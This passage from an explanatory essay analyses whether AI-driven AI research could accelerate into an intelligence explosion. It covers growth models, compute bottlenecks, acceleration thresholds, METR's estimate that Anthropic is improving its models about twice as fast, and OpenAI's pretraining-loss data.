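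People can also get more out of each choice. Anthropic's researchers chose the weak-to-strong problem once, and their agents put 800 hours of work into it. People can choose the next goal while agents pursue the current one. In the example, this would let a team finish a project every 10 days instead of every 19. Where tests take few resources, a company can also make up for poor choices by trying many projects and keeping the ones that work.

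But the human share can grow too, because agents that run ten times as many experiments produce ten times as many results for someone to read. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, lists human review among the bottlenecks that may tighten as the volume of research rises.

### When growth feeds on itself

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces new ideas. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord explains how recent work adapts it to AI:

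rate of increase of *A* = *δ* × *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1 − *β*</sup>

- *A* is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power provides.
- *L* is the total amount of research labour.
- *δ* is the productivity of each researcher.
- *λ* is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
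- *β* is above 0 and allows for ideas getting harder to find. If *β* is 1, the same researchers need twice as long for a 1% gain once *A* has doubled.

If AI systems do all the research, the labour available is the computing power they run on, *C*, multiplied by their efficiency, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation and holding *C* fixed gives

rate of increase of *A* = *k* × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

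and *k* is a constant. Everything depends on whether *r* is above 1, which happens when *λ* is larger than *β*. Each gain in efficiency then adds enough labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

The table compares two invented cases. In the first, *λ* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.4, so *r* is 1.5. In the second, *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 1, so *r* is 0.5. In both, *A* starts at 1 with an initial growth rate of 100% a year.

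| Rise in *A* | Time taken if *r* = 1.5 | Time taken if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 4 | 1 year | 2 years |
| From 4 to 16 | 6 months | 4 years |
| From 16 to 64 | 3 months | 8 years |

When *r* is 1.5, each fourfold rise takes half as long as the one before, and in the equation *A* reaches infinity after two years, which is called a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since some limit would apply first. The equation could still describe much of the rise before that limit.

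*A* measures efficiency, so this is not yet a model of rising intelligence. Ord calls the process it describes a "labour explosion". If *A* rises a thousandfold, a company can run a thousand times as many copies of the same artificial researcher, but if that researcher can't recognise an important question, neither can the copies. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but says nobody using it has modelled that part.

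The equation also assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that people remain essential, which limits total labour to ten times its old level. Once labour reaches that limit, *L* stops growing and, under the first equation, *A* grows more slowly than exponentially. If the share of research that needs people never shrank, it would therefore prevent a lasting explosion unless companies kept hiring more people, but it would not prevent a dangerous burst of progress. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

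### How long each round takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, but a new model arrives only after someone has designed, trained and tested it. Ord argues that the length of this cycle, called the generation time, largely determines how explosive the growth can be.

Suppose each round doubles *A* and takes three months. *A* then grows 16-fold in a year and 256-fold in two years, but it remains finite at every date. Bigger gains per round would not change this, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount.

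If each round takes half as long as the one before, the rounds last 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit within six months. *A* would pass every finite level by then, even if each round added only a single point. Shorter rounds are not always enough, though. Rounds of 3/1, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 months and so on also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length has no limit. The first hundred would take about 15.6 months, and only finitely many would be finished by any given date.

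In practice, rounds of improvement will not become arbitrarily short. Ord notes that designing the next generation of chip-making machines can take decades, and improving pre-training takes months. An agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but it soon runs out of improvements if the underlying model stays the same. Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a fast exponential once they can get no shorter, and finally level off.

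The time people take to choose goals can also set a minimum length for each round. If they need a week to pick each round's goal, and the round cannot start without it, at most 52 rounds fit into a year. This rules out a vertical asymptote but still allows fast growth. If each round improved *A* by 10%, *A* would grow about 142-fold in a year. People would have to take much longer over each choice, or refuse some of the rounds, to keep progress near its present pace.

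### Does computing power limit the loop?

Agents may think of experiments much faster than chips can run them. A thousand more artificial researchers would then add little, because most would be waiting for the same chips. The loop could continue without many more chips if agents could learn as much from small, well-designed experiments as people now learn from large ones, but not if every good idea eventually needs a large test.

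In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this by measuring how AI companies responded to changing prices. If companies use 2% more computing per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 2. Labour and computing can largely replace each other if the elasticity is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other if it is below 1.

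Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models, it was −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two results differ because a unit of computing has become much cheaper relative to wages, while a full-scale experiment has become more expensive as models have grown.

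If the second result is right, an explosion without more chips would require ideas to get easier to find as methods improve. If they did, a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too thin to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing for research as for training. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing and final training runs used 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the elasticities, but they could be wrong if the true ratio changed over the years.

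Cunningham and colleagues add other possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of good data and research that still needs human taste. They also describe a slower loop that could ease some of these bottlenecks, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. In a July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on that paper, reviewed the reasons an acceleration might fade. They found none of the evidence for these reasons overwhelming and concluded that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". This is a modest claim, because a bottleneck could still exist even if the evidence for it is weak.

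### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how strong the loop would have to be for self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. They calculate that acceleration would be self-sustaining if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

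They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has added about 9% to productivity since coding agents appeared. At that rate, ten points would multiply productivity by about 2.4, compared with about 4 at the threshold. They find ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so the loop could cross the threshold soon.

This estimate is very uncertain because it starts from people's impressions of their own productivity, and because there is no public data on how much companies spend on running AI models for research. It implies that the loop would have to become about 1.7 times stronger to reach the threshold, whereas Ramez Naam estimated 5 to 10 times.

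An acceleration might also start and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two stages that each take half the computing, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. However efficient that stage becomes, the total computing can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs.

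Burtsev describes a similar threshold and shows that people can still be part of a loop that crosses it. His measure resembles the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people each patient infects:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next system) / increase in difficulty.

Suppose a small improvement could make researchers 10% more productive, 60% of that benefit survives testing and reaches the next system, and the following improvement is 4% harder to find. The ratio of the remaining 6% gain to the 4% added difficulty is 1.5, so gains grow from one cycle to the next. If the following improvement is 8% harder to find, the ratio is 0.75 and gains die away.

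Human decisions affect the share that survives, which can be higher at a company whose staff quickly pick out and adopt good ideas than in a fully automatic system whose ideas mostly fail in testing. This number can be below 1 at every company and still be above 1 for the industry. If each of two companies sustains 0.7 of its gains by itself and passes another 0.4 to the other, the combined number is 1.1.

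Progress can be fast even when the number is 1 or less. A company that doubles its staff and chips may advance much faster even if no gain makes the next one easier. A loop whose number has just risen above 1 may also look like ordinary progress for a while. The length of the development cycle also limits how quickly anyone would notice. If the number is 2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, no matter how many researchers and chips the company adds.

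### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

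| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 2 times. METR thinks other causes mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

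*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be important evidence in the dispute over computing power, but outsiders cannot assess it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

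A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. It also says that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Overall progress that doubles because of AI implies that researchers are working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three stages:

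1. Models improve through better methods and through more training computing. If the two normally contribute equally and only methods speed up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much labour. The range becomes four to nine times.
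3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra suggests that the current figure may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. Such reports are weak evidence, and Anthropic says that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

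If Cotra's figure is right, the work people still do at the old speed must be less than a tenth of what research used to involve, because a larger share would make a tenfold speed-up impossible. Setting goals could easily fit within that tenth. As the third stage shows, this human share matters more over time, because holding even the present pace requires more labour every year. A company whose human share stayed at 8% could sustain the pace only until AI had multiplied its labour by about 12. After that it would need more people, more chips or a smaller human share.

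nostalgebraist (2024) offers a rival explanation for the acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun that year and still in use. OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that change. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount about a year later and may have got the same one-off benefit, and the fastest models in the industry have not sped up twice.

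The lower figure of 1.4 times for all developers is compatible with this. METR says that figure could also mean that earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI for reasons that Anthropic redacted, so the public cannot tell whether they also rebut nostalgebraist's argument. A second doubling, without faster growth in computing or staff, would be much harder to attribute to the late arrival of reasoning training.

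### OpenAI's pre-training loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published another measure of progress, the pre-training loss of its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is 0.69. At 90%, the loss is 0.11. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt the measure for shared safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that this was urgent enough to outweigh the risk of helping competitors.

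The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company kept out of training. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

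Nobody knows how much useful ability a given fall in loss brings, so this does not show that models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. The faster period had also lasted only about nine months by mid-November, though loss fell as much in that time as it would have in more than five years at the old rate.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that does not involve AI doing research. OpenAI had reportedly struggled for two years to train larger base models. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its problems, applied two years' worth of ordinary human ideas together, and then used computing power that it could not use well before.

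The timing fits this explanation well. Two years of progress at the old rate would account for less than half of the fall, but the troubles would have made the old rate unusually low, and larger training runs could account for some of the rest. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, the fall in loss should slow once it has used up the backlog, but if AI research is driving the fall, it could continue at this pace. A few more models should help distinguish these explanations.

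Broader measures have not shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note from December that tries to explain why. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a better base model need not produce a matching jump in benchmark scores.

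### Faster progress at what?

Pre-training loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and the reasoning model o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

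The benchmarks behind METR's estimate do test the finished models, but mostly on tasks with clear answers. They are also becoming less informative as models approach the maximum score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude from tests of public models that the abilities important for AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Neither loss nor these benchmarks measure whether a model can choose a worthwhile goal. A model could predict every line of a program correctly without being able to tell whether the program was worth writing. These measures are still suitable for finding out how fast self-improvement is proceeding while people choose the goals.

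Ord gives a reason for caution even if one of these curves shoots upwards. Suppose a system answers 99% of questions correctly, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. The average number of questions between mistakes rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, which looks explosive and could go to infinity, while the share of correct answers only rises slowly towards 100%. The system has become very reliable at one kind of task but may not have improved in any other way.

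Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capability, which improves AI methods, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI development, so it could accelerate alone. It would probably still include much of mathematics and programming, so the effects outside AI companies could be large but very uneven.
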